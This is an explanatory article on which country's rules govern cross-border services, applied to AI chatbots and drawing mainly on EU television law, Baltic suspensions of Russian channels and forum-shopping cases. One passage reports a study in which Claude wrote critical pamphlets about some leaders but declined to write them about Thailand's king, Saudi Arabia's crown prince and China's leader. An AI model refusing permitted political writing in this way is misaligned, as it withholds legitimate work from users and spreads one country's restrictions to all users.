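# Country-of-origin and country-of-destination rules for AI model behavior

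## What does it mean for a country's rules to govern an AI model's behavior?

Country-of-origin and country-of-destination rules are two ways of deciding which country regulates a service that crosses borders. Under a country-of-origin rule, a provider must follow only the law of the country where it is established, meaning where it has a stable place of business, wherever its users are. Under a country-of-destination rule, the provider must follow the law of each country where people receive or use the service. European lawyers have argued over the two rules for decades, mostly about television, banking and online shops. The same choice now arises for large AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because a company typically builds a model in one country and people use it in nearly every other.

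A country's rules can be the subject of an AI model's answer, or they can limit what the company supplying the answer may let the model say. Arguments about "whose rules apply" often confuse the two. A model asked for the legal drinking age should tell a user in Britain 18, a user in the United States 21, and a user in some Canadian provinces 19. *Location Not Found* (2026), a study of local bias in multilingual models, lists all three as answers to the English question. The model has to describe a different law to each user, but no law restricts what it may say. When the question is about sex, religion or the conduct of a king, governments disagree about whether the model may answer at all.

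### Who sets the rules

Model behavior norms are the rules, set by law or by the company, for what an AI model says, refuses, discloses or does. Some come from statutes. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is artificial. The operator must also maintain a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users who express thoughts of either to a crisis line. At least every three hours, the operator must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break.

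California's governor has signed more bills since SB 243, including limits on chatbot sessions, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*. Jones and Wirz, in *AI chatbot regulatory developments*, name fifteen US states with chatbot laws of some kind. They compare the result to a Russian doll, because privacy, consumer protection and platform laws apply to the same chatbot alongside the chatbot laws.

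Regulators turn general prohibitions into instructions for particular companies. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, French criminal law makes it an offense to distribute pornography in a way that children can access. The media regulator, ARCOM, can then require a specific site to install an age check, and a site that does not comply risks being blocked. This example concerns websites, but legislatures and regulators ordinarily divide the work this way.

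Much of a chatbot's everyday behavior comes from company policy rather than statute. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), for example, describes hard rules and adjustable defaults. Such norms apply in every country where people use the product unless the company decides otherwise.

### Origin, destination and two neighboring ideas

Television gives the simplest example of an origin rule. A media service provider in one EU member state follows that state's rules even when viewers in other member states watch, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Jurisdiction* explains. The provider's own country is the home state, and the countries where viewers watch are receiving states. SB 243 works the other way. It binds anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available "to a user in the state", so a company in Paris or Seoul with Californian users has to comply. (California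 is a state and not a country, but for this purpose it behaves like one.)

Mankowski (2012), in *Country of Origin Principle*, divides an origin rule into a positive duty on the home state to regulate and a negative duty on receiving states to hold back. The rule appeals to businesses because a company has to learn one legal system instead of twenty-seven. Mankowski nonetheless criticizes it, arguing that a home regulator has little reason to spend scarce resources on protecting foreigners, who have no lobby in its legislature, and that a government may quietly go easy on companies that export. Some of the legal research also shifts to customers and courts in the receiving state, who must work out a law they do not know. Under a destination rule, every seller on a given market faces the same conditions, and the provider must find out what they are. Mankowski's argument about incentives does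 not establish how often regulators have neglected foreign audiences.

Mutual recognition is closely related to the origin rule. One state makes an official decision about a person or business and the others accept it, as when a driver licensed in one member state may drive in the rest. Similarly, a bank licensed in its home state may operate throughout the EU. The other states recognize a specific official act, whereas an origin rule makes them accept a whole body of foreign law. Mankowski doubts that this difference is very deep, and notes that the term "mutual recognition" became politically fashionable after the origin principle had gained a bad reputation. The difference could still matter for AI, because accepting another government's approval of a particular model is a smaller commitment than accepting everything that government permits the model to say.

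Minimum harmonization means that every member state must enforce common rules but may set stricter ones for its own providers. *Article 2* of the EU AI Act is a small-scale example, since it lets member states keep or adopt rules more favorable to workers whose employers use AI systems. Full harmonization would leave no room for stricter national rules. Common minimum rules narrow the differences between countries, and an origin rule determines which country's law applies where differences remain. If the common minimum is low, the rules a provider must follow under an origin rule depend heavily on where it is based.

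### Where does a model come from?

Suppose a company based in California trains a model in Texas, sells it to Europeans through a subsidiary in Dublin, and answers a user in Madrid from servers in Finland. California, Texas, Dublin and Finland could each arguably count as the model's origin.

For online services within the EU, the *Directive on electronic commerce* (2000) gives a fairly definite answer. A provider is established where it actually pursues its economic activity, through a fixed establishment and for an indefinite period. If it has several such places, the relevant one is the place from which it provides the service in question or, in doubtful cases, the center of its activities relating to that service. Finland does not qualify, because the technical means needed to provide a service do not in themselves amount to an establishment. Training the model in Texas would not by itself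 meet the test either. The California headquarters cannot give the company a home state under the directive, which does not cover services supplied by providers established outside the Union. Ireland is the home state if the Dublin subsidiary really provides the service. If the subsidiary is little more than a letterbox company, the service has no European origin and the company cannot invoke the directive's origin rule against Spain.

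Mankowski points out that European laws have no uniform definition of "country of origin". Banking and insurance rules mostly use the primary place of business, while under the e-commerce rules a branch or subsidiary can be enough. He suggests that "place of business principle" would be the more accurate name.

AI researchers usually use "origin" to mean the country of the organization that developed a model, as Wang and Suresh (2026) do in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* They ran Qwen3-8B, a model from China, locally with their own software setup. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are free to download, and the developer need not have any contact with the user. The business responsible for the service may therefore be in a different country from the one where training shaped the model's behavior. A rule based on the place of business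 lets a regulator contact that business, but the business may not be able to change the model.

### Where does an answer arrive?

"Destination" has at least as many meanings as "origin". California's SB 243, as worded, applies to users who are in the state, so it covers a French tourist in Los Angeles but not a Californian on holiday in France. Under the European Union's e-commerce directive, by contrast, consumers keep the mandatory contractual protections of the member state where they have their habitual residence. The French tourist might therefore be covered by California's rules on suicide protocols and by French consumer protections when buying a subscription.

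A model's output may also be used in a different country from the one where it was requested. The EU AI Act applies to providers and deployers (organizations that use an AI system under their own authority) outside the Union when the system's output "is used in the Union". If a consultancy in Toronto uses a model to score job applicants for a client in Lyon, the Act can apply even though nobody in France prompted the model.

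None of these provisions depends on nationality, but nationality can determine which answer is correct. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a test of multilingual knowledge, has a category of "region-conditional" questions, whose correct answers depend on the relevant jurisdiction or institutional system. Voting eligibility is one of its typical cases. A Portuguese citizen in Luxembourg asking about voting in Portugal's parliamentary election needs an answer based on Portuguese law, wherever the phone is.

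### Rules, authorities and courts

Even when the country of origin or destination is settled, three questions remain: whose rules apply, which authority enforces them, and which courts hear a claim. People often assume that one country supplies all three answers. *Country of Origin vs Article 6(1) Rome II* (Lundstedt, 2026) recounts a Swedish dispute over cosmetics that shows how the answers can involve different countries.

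KTF Organisation, a service company for the Swedish cosmetics industry, sued the German seller Parfümerie Akzente in Sweden, alleging misleading statements on the seller's website and products without proper labels. The lower court applied Swedish marketing law and ruled against the German company. It reasoned that the origin rule made no difference because both countries' rules implemented a fully harmonized EU directive, so the Swedish rules could not be stricter.

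On appeal, the Swedish court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice, which held that labeling requirements fall outside the e-commerce directive's "coordinated field", the matters on which the directive stops member states from applying their own rules to providers from other member states. It did not answer the question about the origin rule itself. In March 2025 the Swedish appeal court applied German law to the website statements and rejected that part of the claim, but in the same case it applied Swedish law to the labels and upheld an injunction against the seller.

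Whether it was right to do so is unsettled. The European Union said in the e-commerce directive that it was not adding rules on private international law (the body of law that determines which country's law governs a cross-border dispute) or dealing with the jurisdiction of courts. Rome II, a later EU regulation of equal rank, applies the law of the affected market in cases of unfair competition. Lundstedt considers the conflict between the two unresolved and hoped the Swedish Supreme Court would take the case. Mankowski thinks the origin principle is inherently a rule for choosing between laws, and that the EU avoided admitting this in the directive for political reasons.

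Who enforces a rule varies independently of both. A domestic company brought the Swedish case, while a regulator issues the orders in the French one. Under SB 243, an injured person can sue for an injunction and for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A state office will collect annual reports from operators starting in July 2027, but the statute does not let that office fine them. A government could therefore accept an origin rule for regulators and still let its own residents sue at home.

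### Three requests

Three requests will serve as test cases, because they put different kinds of norm under strain.

In Request A, a minor asks a chatbot for sexual role-play. Most governments want to protect the child, but they differ on details such as the age limit and how much the company must know about the user. SB 243 requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct, but only for users the operator knows are minors. A purely written scene could fall outside both prohibitions. A company's own policy may well be stricter.

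In Request B, a user in a country that restricts content about same-sex relationships asks about them. Here governments disagree about the aim itself, since one treats the information as ordinary and another wants it withheld. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) promises that localization may affect language or tone but cannot alter the substance or balance of facts. It also promises to tell users when legal requirements have led to an omission, and why. It is not obvious how the two promises fit together in a country that bans the topic.

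A country's speech restrictions may also affect a model's answers when the model hasn't been adapted for that country. AP's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study by the Meta Oversight Board in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude wrote pamphlets critical of Donald Trump and King Charles III but declined to write them about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince and China's leader. If a model treats a subject as off limits wherever the user is, one country's restriction affects users in every country.

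In request C, a user asks about unemployment benefits without naming a country. No government objects to an answer, but it is unclear which country's law the answer should describe. The provider's home law is the wrong default, since Irish benefit rules don't help an unemployed person in Madrid. Wang and Suresh tested seven models on 60 prompts of this kind, in English and Chinese, under three sets of instructions, and recorded which country each of the 2,520 responses assumed. When they told the models to give a single answer, 74.5% of responses to English prompts used US rules and 53.3% of responses to Chinese prompts used China's. Without that instruction, the models more often compared countries or stayed general, but all seven still showed the same link between the prompt's language and the country assumed.

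Wang and Suresh do not attribute this to language alone, because translation and hidden instructions from the providers could contribute. Language is also a poor guide to a user's location, since *Location Not Found* matches Spanish with twenty places and English with seven. Wang and Suresh recommend that the chatbot ask where the user is, or state at the start which country's rules it is describing.

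## How does European law decide which country regulates a television channel?

For most of the twentieth century, a European government could control television by controlling the transmitters. Most countries had one or a few public broadcasters, anyone else needed a state license to go on air, and signals faded not far beyond the border. This changed in the 1980s, when a single satellite could reach homes in many countries and cable companies passed foreign channels on to their subscribers, which European law calls retransmission. A channel without a transmitter in Sweden could now show Swedish viewers advertising that Swedish law prohibited.

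In *Sacchi* (1974), the Court of Justice held that a television signal is a service, which brought it under the treaty's freedom to provide services across borders. But in *Debauve* (1980), the Court let Belgium ban advertising on cable television, including on foreign channels, because no common European rules existed. By the late 1980s, a broadcaster that wanted to reach all twelve member states could face different advertising rules in each one.

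### The 1989 bargain

The Television without Frontiers Directive of 1989 required every member state to enforce common minimum rules against the broadcasters under its jurisdiction. These rules limited advertising time, banned tobacco advertising, protected minors from pornography and gratuitous violence, and prohibited incitement to hatred on grounds of race, sex, religion or nationality. In return, no state could restrict channels from other member states on grounds that the directive's rules covered. A government could still set stricter rules for its own broadcasters.

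*The Transmission State Principle* (2004) recounts that some observers thought this meant the end of national sovereignty over broadcasting. Receiving states gave up their own checks on foreign programs and had to rely on the home state's. The arrangement therefore depended on home regulators being willing and able to act on behalf of viewers abroad.

The EU has revised the directive several times but kept that bargain. The 1989 text did not define which broadcasters were under a state's jurisdiction, and in 1996 the Court ruled against the United Kingdom for relying on the place of transmission instead of the place of establishment. A 1997 revision spelled out the test. A 2007 revision added on-demand services and gave the law its present name, the Audiovisual Media Services Directive. The EU consolidated the text in 2010 and extended it to video-sharing platforms in 2018. The European Audiovisual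 Observatory points out that the phrase "country of origin" still appears only in the directive's introductory recitals, not in its articles.

At the end of 2024, 23% of television channels in Europe targeted viewers in at least one territory outside the country with jurisdiction over them, according to Hermanns (2025) in *Approaching jurisdictional issues in European audiovisual law*. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must evaluate the directive by December 19, 2026, and propose changes if it thinks they are needed.

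### Finding the home state

The current test is in Article 2 of the European Union's *Directive 2010/13/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010). A regulator works through it in order and stops at the first step that fits:

1. If the provider has its head office in a member state and makes its editorial decisions there too, that state has jurisdiction.
2. If the head office is in one member state and the editorial decisions happen in another, the state where a significant part of the program-related workforce operates has jurisdiction. If a significant part works in each, the head office decides. If neither state has a significant part, jurisdiction goes to the state where the provider first lawfully began its activity, as long as it keeps a stable and effective link with that state's economy.
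3. If only the head office or only the editorial decision-making is inside the Union, that member state has jurisdiction, but only if a significant part of the workforce operates there.
4. If none of this applies, jurisdiction goes to the state from which the provider sends its signal up to a satellite (the "uplink") or, failing that, to the state whose satellite capacity it uses.
5. If the answer is still unclear, the general treaty rules on establishment apply.

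Each member state must keep an up-to-date list of the providers under its jurisdiction and the criterion it relied on for each. It must send the list to the Commission, which publishes it in a central database. When two states disagree about which of them has jurisdiction, they take the matter to the Commission, which can ask for an opinion from the European Board for Media Services, the successor to a group of national media regulators called ERGA.

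The test depends on where the people who decide what a channel airs work, not where its audience is. A channel can broadcast in Swedish, sell its advertising in Sweden and have no viewers in the Netherlands, but the Netherlands still regulates it if its managers and staff work in Amsterdam. At an AI company, the closest equivalent to an editorial decision is probably writing a behavior policy such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which may happen far from the office that contracts with European users.

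RTL 4 and RTL 5, two channels aimed at Dutch viewers, were run by a company split between two countries. *The Transmission State Principle* reports that the company, Holland Media Group, had its head office in Luxembourg but made its editorial decisions in the Netherlands, so the first step of the test did not settle which country's law applied. The second step depends on where the staff work. A major part of the workforce was in the Netherlands, so the Dutch media regulator concluded in February 2002 that Dutch law applied. If significant parts of the staff had worked in both countries, Luxembourg law would have applied because the head office was there.

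In April 2001 the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, placed both channels under Luxembourg's more lenient law because the strategic and commercial decisions were made there. The Commission had started infringement proceedings against the Netherlands and closed them after a Council of State ruling. The Dutch regulator and the Commission also disagreed about whether the responsible broadcaster was Holland Media Group or CLT-UFA, a satellite broadcaster with a Luxembourg license. Someone has to decide which company is the provider before Article 2 can be used to determine where it is located.

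A company's registered address can also be misleading. The channel NTV Mir Lithuania had a British license through Baltic Media Alliance, a company registered in the UK. According to Kokoly (2020), in *Exceptions to the Principle of Free Transmission and Retransmission*, Lithuanian authorities objected that the company had only one employee in Britain, at an address it shared with more than 200 others. They also claimed that a sister company employed 200 people in Riga to distribute this channel and four others, and that the satellite uplink was in Riga. The British regulator, Ofcom, maintained that the company was established in the UK, and its view prevailed for the time being. Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe, an adviser to the Court of Justice, later wrote that if the editorial decisions were made in Russia, Britain would have jurisdiction only if a significant part of the workforce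 was there. Otherwise the satellite criteria would apply, and if Lithuania's account was correct, they would give jurisdiction to Latvia.

The satellite criteria give a broadcaster from outside the EU a regulator inside it and the right to free retransmission, but they require only a weak link to the regulating country. A member state with a large satellite operator complained that channels under investigation for incitement to hatred had moved their uplinks, some of them several times, so the competent regulator kept changing. The European Commission's *Reporting on the application of Directive 2010/13/EU "Audiovisual Media Services Directive"* (2020), which covers 2014 to 2019, records the complaint. The Commission's 2024 report of the same title, which covers 2019 to 2022, adds that no central register of uplinks exists.

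A channel that reaches Europe over the internet from Moscow, with no establishment or satellite link in the Union, gets no such protection. Every member state where people can receive it may apply its own law, although some report difficulty enforcing it. A Russian broadcaster could therefore gain protection from Lithuanian law by using a ground station in Sweden.

### When a receiving state may step in

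Article 3 lets a receiving state restrict a foreign channel in a few serious situations. European lawyers call such a permitted exception a derogation. The European Union set out two ordinary procedures and an urgent one in the 2018 revision:

| | Hatred, minors or public health | Terrorism or public security | Urgent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Incitement to violence or hatred, content that may harm minors, or a serious and grave risk to public health | Public provocation to commit a terrorist offense, or a serious and grave risk to public security | Same as for terrorism or public security |
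| Earlier conduct in the previous 12 months | At least two occasions | At least one occasion | None needed |
| Notice | Written notice to the provider, the home state and the Commission | Written notice to the provider, the home state and the Commission | Notice to the home state and the Commission as soon as possible, with reasons for the urgency |
| Consultation | One month to find a settlement with the home state | None needed | None needed |
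| Time limit for the receiving state | None | None | One month after the alleged infringement |
| Commission's review | Within three months | Within three months | "In the shortest possible time" |

An infringement of the content rules must be manifest, serious and grave. In both ordinary procedures, the state gives notice of what it intends to do if the conduct happens again, and the broadcaster must have a chance to respond. If the Commission lacks information, it can pause its three-month deadline for up to a month.

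Latvia's 2021 action against Rossiya RTR, a Russian channel that reached it from Sweden, followed the first column of the table. ERGA's opinion on the case (2021) describes a letter in which the Latvian regulator set out violations and said it would restrict the channel if another followed within 12 months of July 10, 2020. The regulator suspended the channel for a year on February 8, 2021. The Commission approved the suspension on May 7, one day before three months had passed.

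Under Article 3, Latvia could act without waiting for the Commission's approval, because the receiving state acts first and the Commission can order it to stop afterwards. Article 4 has a separate anti-circumvention procedure for broadcasters that settle abroad to avoid stricter rules, and it requires the Commission's approval in advance.

Governments and broadcasters have long complained that the ordinary procedure is too demanding. In 2003 the German public broadcasters ARD and ZDF said that its conditions "can hardly be met in practice". The consultation then lasted 15 days and the Commission had two months to decide, so on paper the procedure has since become slower. The 2018 revision made things easier in another respect by adding the public security ground and extending the urgent procedure, previously available only for on-demand services, to television. For the Commission's report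 on 2014 to 2019, most member states said they had no specific concerns about the cooperation procedures, but some found them too complicated and slow.

The grounds in Article 3 leave out much that governments care about. A receiving state cannot use them merely because a program is inaccurate, biased or insulting to a head of state. The protection of minors is one of the grounds, but differences over age limits still cause trouble. Several member states told the European Commission that regulators cooperate well when a channel has broken its home state's rules, but have difficulty when the home authority considers a program suitable for an age group and the receiving authority does not. A state would struggle to present such a difference as a manifest, serious and grave infringement. A similar problem would arise with Request A, in which a minor asks for sexual role-play, if governments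 agreed that children need protection but set different ages.

### The Baltic suspensions

The Commission made five formal decisions under Article 3 between 2014 and 2022. All five concerned incitement to hatred on Russian state channels that reached Lithuania or Latvia from Sweden. Both countries have sizable Russian-speaking minorities.

| State and channel | Start | Length | Commission's approval |
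|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania, RTR Planeta | April 13, 2015 | 3 months | July 10, 2015 |
| Lithuania, RTR Planeta | November 21, 2016 | 3 months | February 17, 2017 |
| Lithuania, RTR Planeta | February 23, 2018 | 12 months | May 4, 2018 |
| Latvia, Rossiya RTR | 2019 | 3 months | May 3, 2019 |
| Latvia, Rossiya RTR | February 2021 | 12 months | May 7, 2021 |

Lithuania's media regulator called the first of these a milestone. Euronews' *Russian state-owned RTR taken off air in Lithuania* (2015) reports the regulator's chairman as saying that no EU regulator had ever taken a whole channel off the air before. The table doesn't include all of the regulator's suspensions; the Radio and Television Commission of Lithuania's *Decision to Suspend Retransmission of 6 Russian Language TV Programmes* (2022) counts 11, of five channels, between 2013 and 2018. Only three of them led to a European Commission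 decision.

Sweden's response to the earliest complaints shows that a home state can fail to regulate a channel even when it isn't favoring that channel. Kokoly describes how one Swedish authority after another found it had no power to act. The broadcasting commission had no impartiality or accuracy rules for satellite channels. The Chancellor of Justice, who alone prosecutes offenses against freedom of expression, concluded that the programs were neither broadcast from Sweden nor intended for reception there. The police saw no sign of a crime under Swedish law. EU law made Sweden responsible for the channel because of its uplink, but the Chancellor treated the channel as foreign.

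Mankowski predicted that home regulators would have little incentive to protect foreigners. In this case, viewers in Vilnius went unprotected for a different reason. The regulators lacked the legal powers to act, and a larger budget would not have changed that.

The Commission examined the programs themselves when it reviewed the suspensions. RTR Planeta argued that it was not responsible for the opinions of talk-show guests. The Commission replied that a broadcaster has editorial responsibility for its programs, including what people say in them, because it selects and schedules them. In the 2021 case, the offending statements included calls for a military invasion of the Baltic states, according to Ó Fathaigh's legal note on the decision, *European Commission* (2021). The Commission gave weight to the hosts' failure to correct the statements or distance themselves from them.

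It deferred more to national authorities on penalties, letting them choose the length of a suspension and objecting only if it was manifestly disproportionate. It accepted Lithuania's increase from three months to twelve because two earlier suspensions had not changed the channel's behavior.

The Commission approved the first suspension three days before it was due to end and, according to Rusche's *European Commission approves three-month ban of Russian TV station "RTR Planeta"*, the second four days before. Even if the Commission had found either measure unlawful, RTR Planeta would still have lost nearly three months on air.

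A receiving state enforces a suspension through companies on its own territory. It can stop them from distributing the channel, but the derogation does not let it fine the foreign broadcaster. In April 2018 Lithuania's regulator fined Init, a domestic cable and internet television company, 150,000 euros for not complying with the suspension of RTR Planeta (Radio and Television Commission of Lithuania, *150 000 Euro Fine Imposed on UAB "Init"*, 2018).

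It is doubtful that the suspensions kept people from watching. Kokoly cites evidence that Baltic viewers turned to other Russian channels or found the same broadcasts on YouTube and other open platforms, but he gives no figures for how many did so. The number matters because a suspension that drives away most casual viewers could be worthwhile even if determined ones get around it.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, regulators in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland suspended Russian and Belarusian channels on grounds of public security. Latvia's regulator, NEPLP, banned Rossiya RTR for five years, Rossiya 24 for four and TV Centre International for three. Lithuania suspended six channels for three or five years. These are long periods for measures that the directive calls provisional. According to the European Commission, the four states used the urgent procedure, which requires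 a formal decision only if the Commission finds a measure incompatible with EU law, and it made no such finding.

Each of these bans covered only the country that imposed it. Some Russian state media then tried to return by satellite, and one member state complained that the directive offered no way to restrict such content across the Union. Latvia's regulator urged regulators in other countries to use the evidence it had collected to impose their own bans. The EU banned the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik throughout the Union in 2022, but through economic sanctions, which Hermanns treats as legally distinct from the television rules. The European Media Freedom Act of 2024 added a procedure for regulators to coordinate against media services from outside the EU.

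### Measures that need no derogation

Receiving states have also looked for measures that leave the channel on the air and so do not need to rely on Article 3. The Court of Justice has ruled on three such measures, one aimed at an advertiser, one at an organization and one at a method of distribution.

In *De Agostini* (1997), a publisher had advertised a children's magazine on TV3, a channel that broadcast to Sweden by satellite from Britain. Swedish broadcasting law banned television advertising aimed at children under 12. The Court held that Sweden could not apply this ban to broadcasts from other member states, because the directive already had its own rules on advertising and minors, and Sweden would be adding a second check to Britain's. But Sweden could use its law on misleading advertising against the advertiser, because that law applied to all media and did not specifically regulate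 television content. The Court allowed this as long as it did not prevent the retransmission of the channel itself.

In *Mesopotamia Broadcast and Roj TV* (2011), a receiving state acted against the broadcaster. Roj TV was a Danish company that broadcast by satellite, mainly in Kurdish. In 2008 Germany banned it and the company that held its license, Mesopotamia Broadcast, from all activities in Germany. German authorities said Roj TV's programs called for violence between Kurds and Turks and helped the PKK, a Kurdish organization on the EU's terrorist list, recruit fighters. A Danish broadcasting board had already examined the programs and found no incitement to hatred.

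The Court thought that the conduct, as the German court described it, amounted to incitement to hatred. But it held that only the Danish authorities could decide whether Roj TV had engaged in it, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Germany cannot prevent the retransmission on its territory of programmes in Kurdish* (2011) explains. Germany could still enforce its general law on associations, stop Roj TV from producing programs in Germany, and prohibit screenings in public places such as stadiums. It could not stop people from watching at home, and the German court had to verify that the ban did not have that effect in practice.

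Danish courts eventually convicted Roj TV of terrorism offenses for programs broadcast between 2006 and 2010, fined it and withdrew its license, according to ECHRCaseLaw's *Condemnation of a broadcaster for violating counter-terrorism provisions*. A home state can change its position on a broadcaster, or reach a different result through criminal law, but until then the receiving state has to tolerate programs that its own authorities consider dangerous.

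*Baltic Media Alliance* (2019) went furthest in favor of the receiving state. In April 2016 NTV Mir Lithuania showed a program about Lithuanians and Latvians who collaborated in the Holocaust. The Lithuanian regulator judged that the program spread false information and incited hatred against the Baltic states. It ordered distributors to offer the channel only in pay-to-view packages for 12 months, but did not suspend it. The channel's owner argued that the order was in effect a restriction of retransmission.

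The Court disagreed. According to the summary in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-622/17* (2019), a measure falls outside the directive if it pursues a public policy objective and regulates how a channel reaches consumers without preventing its retransmission "as such". Lithuanians could still watch the channel legally by subscribing, and the Court did not regard the order as a second check on the channel's broadcasts.

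That last point is hard to accept, because the regulator examined a particular program and imposed the order because of what it said. The order differs from a suspension in severity, since viewers could still get the channel if they paid. The ruling leaves a government considerable room to shrink a foreign channel's audience without proving repeated infringements or consulting the home state. A government could try something similar with a chatbot by allowing it only in paid subscriptions. The Advocate General also checked the Lithuanian order against the treaty's freedom to provide services and found it justified and proportionate, so measures outside the directive are still subject to EU law.

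The ruling was of little practical use to Lithuania, which had withdrawn the order in June 2016, five weeks after issuing it, and started the suspension procedure instead. In 2015 it had also told distributors to move RTR Planeta into paid packages, but it canceled that measure when the Commission signaled that it broke EU law, according to the Lithuania Tribune's *Lithuanian media watchdog may suspend RTR Planeta broadcasts*. A year after the Court approved restricting channels to paid packages, Kokoly knew of no member state that was doing so.

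## Did broadcasters move to countries with lenient rules?

A channel's home state depends mainly on where its managers and staff work, so a company can choose its regulator by choosing where to put them. Regulators call this forum shopping when the company picks a place for its lenient rules or lenient regulator. Many channels did settle outside the countries they targeted. Their reasons are much harder to establish, and under EU law those reasons can determine which country's rules a channel must follow.

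### Free choice and evasion

The EU treaties give companies freedom of establishment, the right to set up in any member state. In the 1990s the Court of Justice had to decide when a broadcaster had misused that right.

TV10 was a commercial channel based in Luxembourg and intended for Dutch viewers. Dutch law reserved national airtime for non-commercial associations that represented social, cultural or religious groups, so TV10 could not have broadcast from the Netherlands. The Dutch media regulator noted that Dutch nationals largely ran the company day to day, that its advertisements were made in the Netherlands, and that it had cable contracts only there and in Luxembourg. In September 1989 the regulator concluded that TV10 had gone to Luxembourg to escape Dutch law, and kept it off Dutch cable. TV10 then decided not to broadcast at all.

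In *TV10 SA v Commissariaat voor de Media* (1994), the European Court of Justice sided with the regulator. It held that TV10 was providing a cross-border service whatever its motive, but that a state may treat a foreign broadcaster as domestic if the broadcaster directs its activities wholly or principally at that state and settled abroad to avoid that state's rules.

Three years later the Court seemed to go the other way in *VT4 Ltd v Vlaamse Gemeenschap* (1997). VT4 was a London company with a British satellite license. It broadcast to Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, and had an office there that dealt with advertisers and gathered news. Another company, VTM, held a legal monopoly on commercial television in Flanders. The Flemish culture minister refused to let VT4 onto the cable network, partly because he considered it a Flemish company that had settled abroad to get around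 Flemish law. The Court held that aiming every program and advertisement at Flanders did not prove that VT4 was established outside Britain, because a company does not have to offer its services in the country where it is based.

The two rulings are compatible because the Court was answering different questions. The Belgian judges asked how to identify the state with jurisdiction over VT4, and the Court told them to look for the center of its activities. In the earlier case, the Dutch Council of State had already found that TV10 went to Luxembourg with the evident intention of avoiding Dutch law, and the Court only had to decide the legal consequences. A foreign audience is therefore not enough to show abuse, and the receiving state also has to show why the company settled where it did.

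### Who moved, and why

Britain and Luxembourg attracted the most channels. Both had lighter rules for satellite channels aimed abroad than for channels aimed at their own viewers, according to Harcourt's *Institution-driven Competition*, a study of the 1989 directive's effects. A company with its headquarters in Britain could get a "non-domestic" satellite license, which was exempt from ownership limits and many other British rules. The British regulator gave such licenses to several broadcasters that their own countries had refused to license. Harcourt considers it clear that some channels aimed at Sweden took British licenses to bypass Scandinavian advertising law. But she notes that some companies went to Luxembourg simply because their home countries had no frequencies left.

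According to Harcourt, neither government set out to attract foreign channels. The British exemption came out of a domestic dispute over how much of the media Rupert Murdoch could own. Other countries did not loosen their own rules to win companies back, contrary to the theory of a regulatory "race to the bottom". Harcourt attributes most of the later deregulation to the Court of Justice. She claims that the Court ruled against member states in every such case, but the Netherlands won *TV10*.

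ERGA (2016) surveyed national media regulators about forum shopping, and 27 answered. Many said the origin rule allowed it. They used the term both for avoiding stricter rules and for avoiding a regulator that monitors more actively. Ten regulators, including those of Germany, France and Norway, said the incentive was strongest when a service did not need to be located near its audience. The Czech regulator gave the example of satellite companies that moved to a country whose law does not regulate retransmission.

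Fifteen authorities pointed out that companies also choose a country for its taxes, labor law, production industry or location. The British and Luxembourg authorities were among these fifteen but not among the ten. This is unsurprising, since a regulator that hosts foreign channels has an incentive to credit its country's production industry rather than its own leniency, while one that has lost channels has an incentive to blame lenient rules elsewhere. ERGA also cites a study by IDATE Consulting, which found that corporate taxation played an important role in where North American video services settled in Europe.

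Counting channels doesn't show whether broadcasters moved to countries with lenient rules. Hermanns reports that 23% of television channels and 13% of on-demand and video-sharing services targeted another country at the end of 2024. Both figures include services that also target their home country, and a pan-European news channel counts the same as a channel that moved to avoid a rule.

The media regulator of French-speaking Belgium looked at services aimed at its territory and found that many did not follow its stricter rules, for example on advertising in children's programs and contributions to local production. According to ERGA, those services had 32% of the television audience and 70% of the television advertising market. Strict national rules can therefore have much less effect even if no company moved because of them.

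Brexit forced many broadcasters to choose a new home state. After the transition period ended on December 31, 2020, a British license no longer gave a channel the right to free retransmission under the directive, so companies that had served the continent from London needed a base inside the EU. Discovery, for example, took Dutch licenses for many of its European channels. These moves show that broadcasters valued access to the whole EU market enough to relocate for it. They are weak evidence about leniency, because the companies had to move regardless of what they thought of British rules. Their choice of new country is better evidence. A channel for Swedish viewers that moved to Stockholm would have accepted Sweden's advertising rules, while one that moved to another EU country might have been avoiding them. But the company might also have chosen that country for its taxes or because it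 already had staff there.

### The anti-circumvention procedure

Article 4 of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive turns the principle of *TV10* into a formal procedure. In its current form, which the European Union adopted in 2018, it has five steps:

1. The receiving state must have adopted "more detailed or stricter" rules in the public interest, and must consider that the service is wholly or mostly directed at its territory. It can then ask the home state to address the problem.
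2. If the request is substantiated, the home state asks the broadcaster to comply with those rules. Within two months, it tells the receiving state and the Commission what came of this and, if there is no solution, explains why.
3. If the receiving state is not satisfied, it may plan measures of its own. It needs evidence that the broadcaster established itself in the home state in order to circumvent the stricter rules. The evidence must allow circumvention to be "reasonably established", but the state does not have to prove intention.
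4. The receiving state notifies the Commission and the home state of the measures it plans and its reasons. It must also let the broadcaster respond to the allegation and to the proposed measures.
5. The Commission asks the European Board for Media Services for an opinion. It then decides within three months, which it can extend by up to a month if it needs more information from the receiving state.

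The measures must also be objectively necessary, non-discriminatory and proportionate. A state must meet every condition and get the Commission's approval before it can act.

In the second step, the home state has to ask the broadcaster to comply, but the broadcaster can refuse. When ERGA surveyed its members about an earlier version of this step, very few had obtained an entirely positive result. Norway's regulator reported that some broadcasters had complied voluntarily after a formal request. No regulator reported having proved deliberate circumvention. ERGA asked the Commission to clarify and simplify the procedure.

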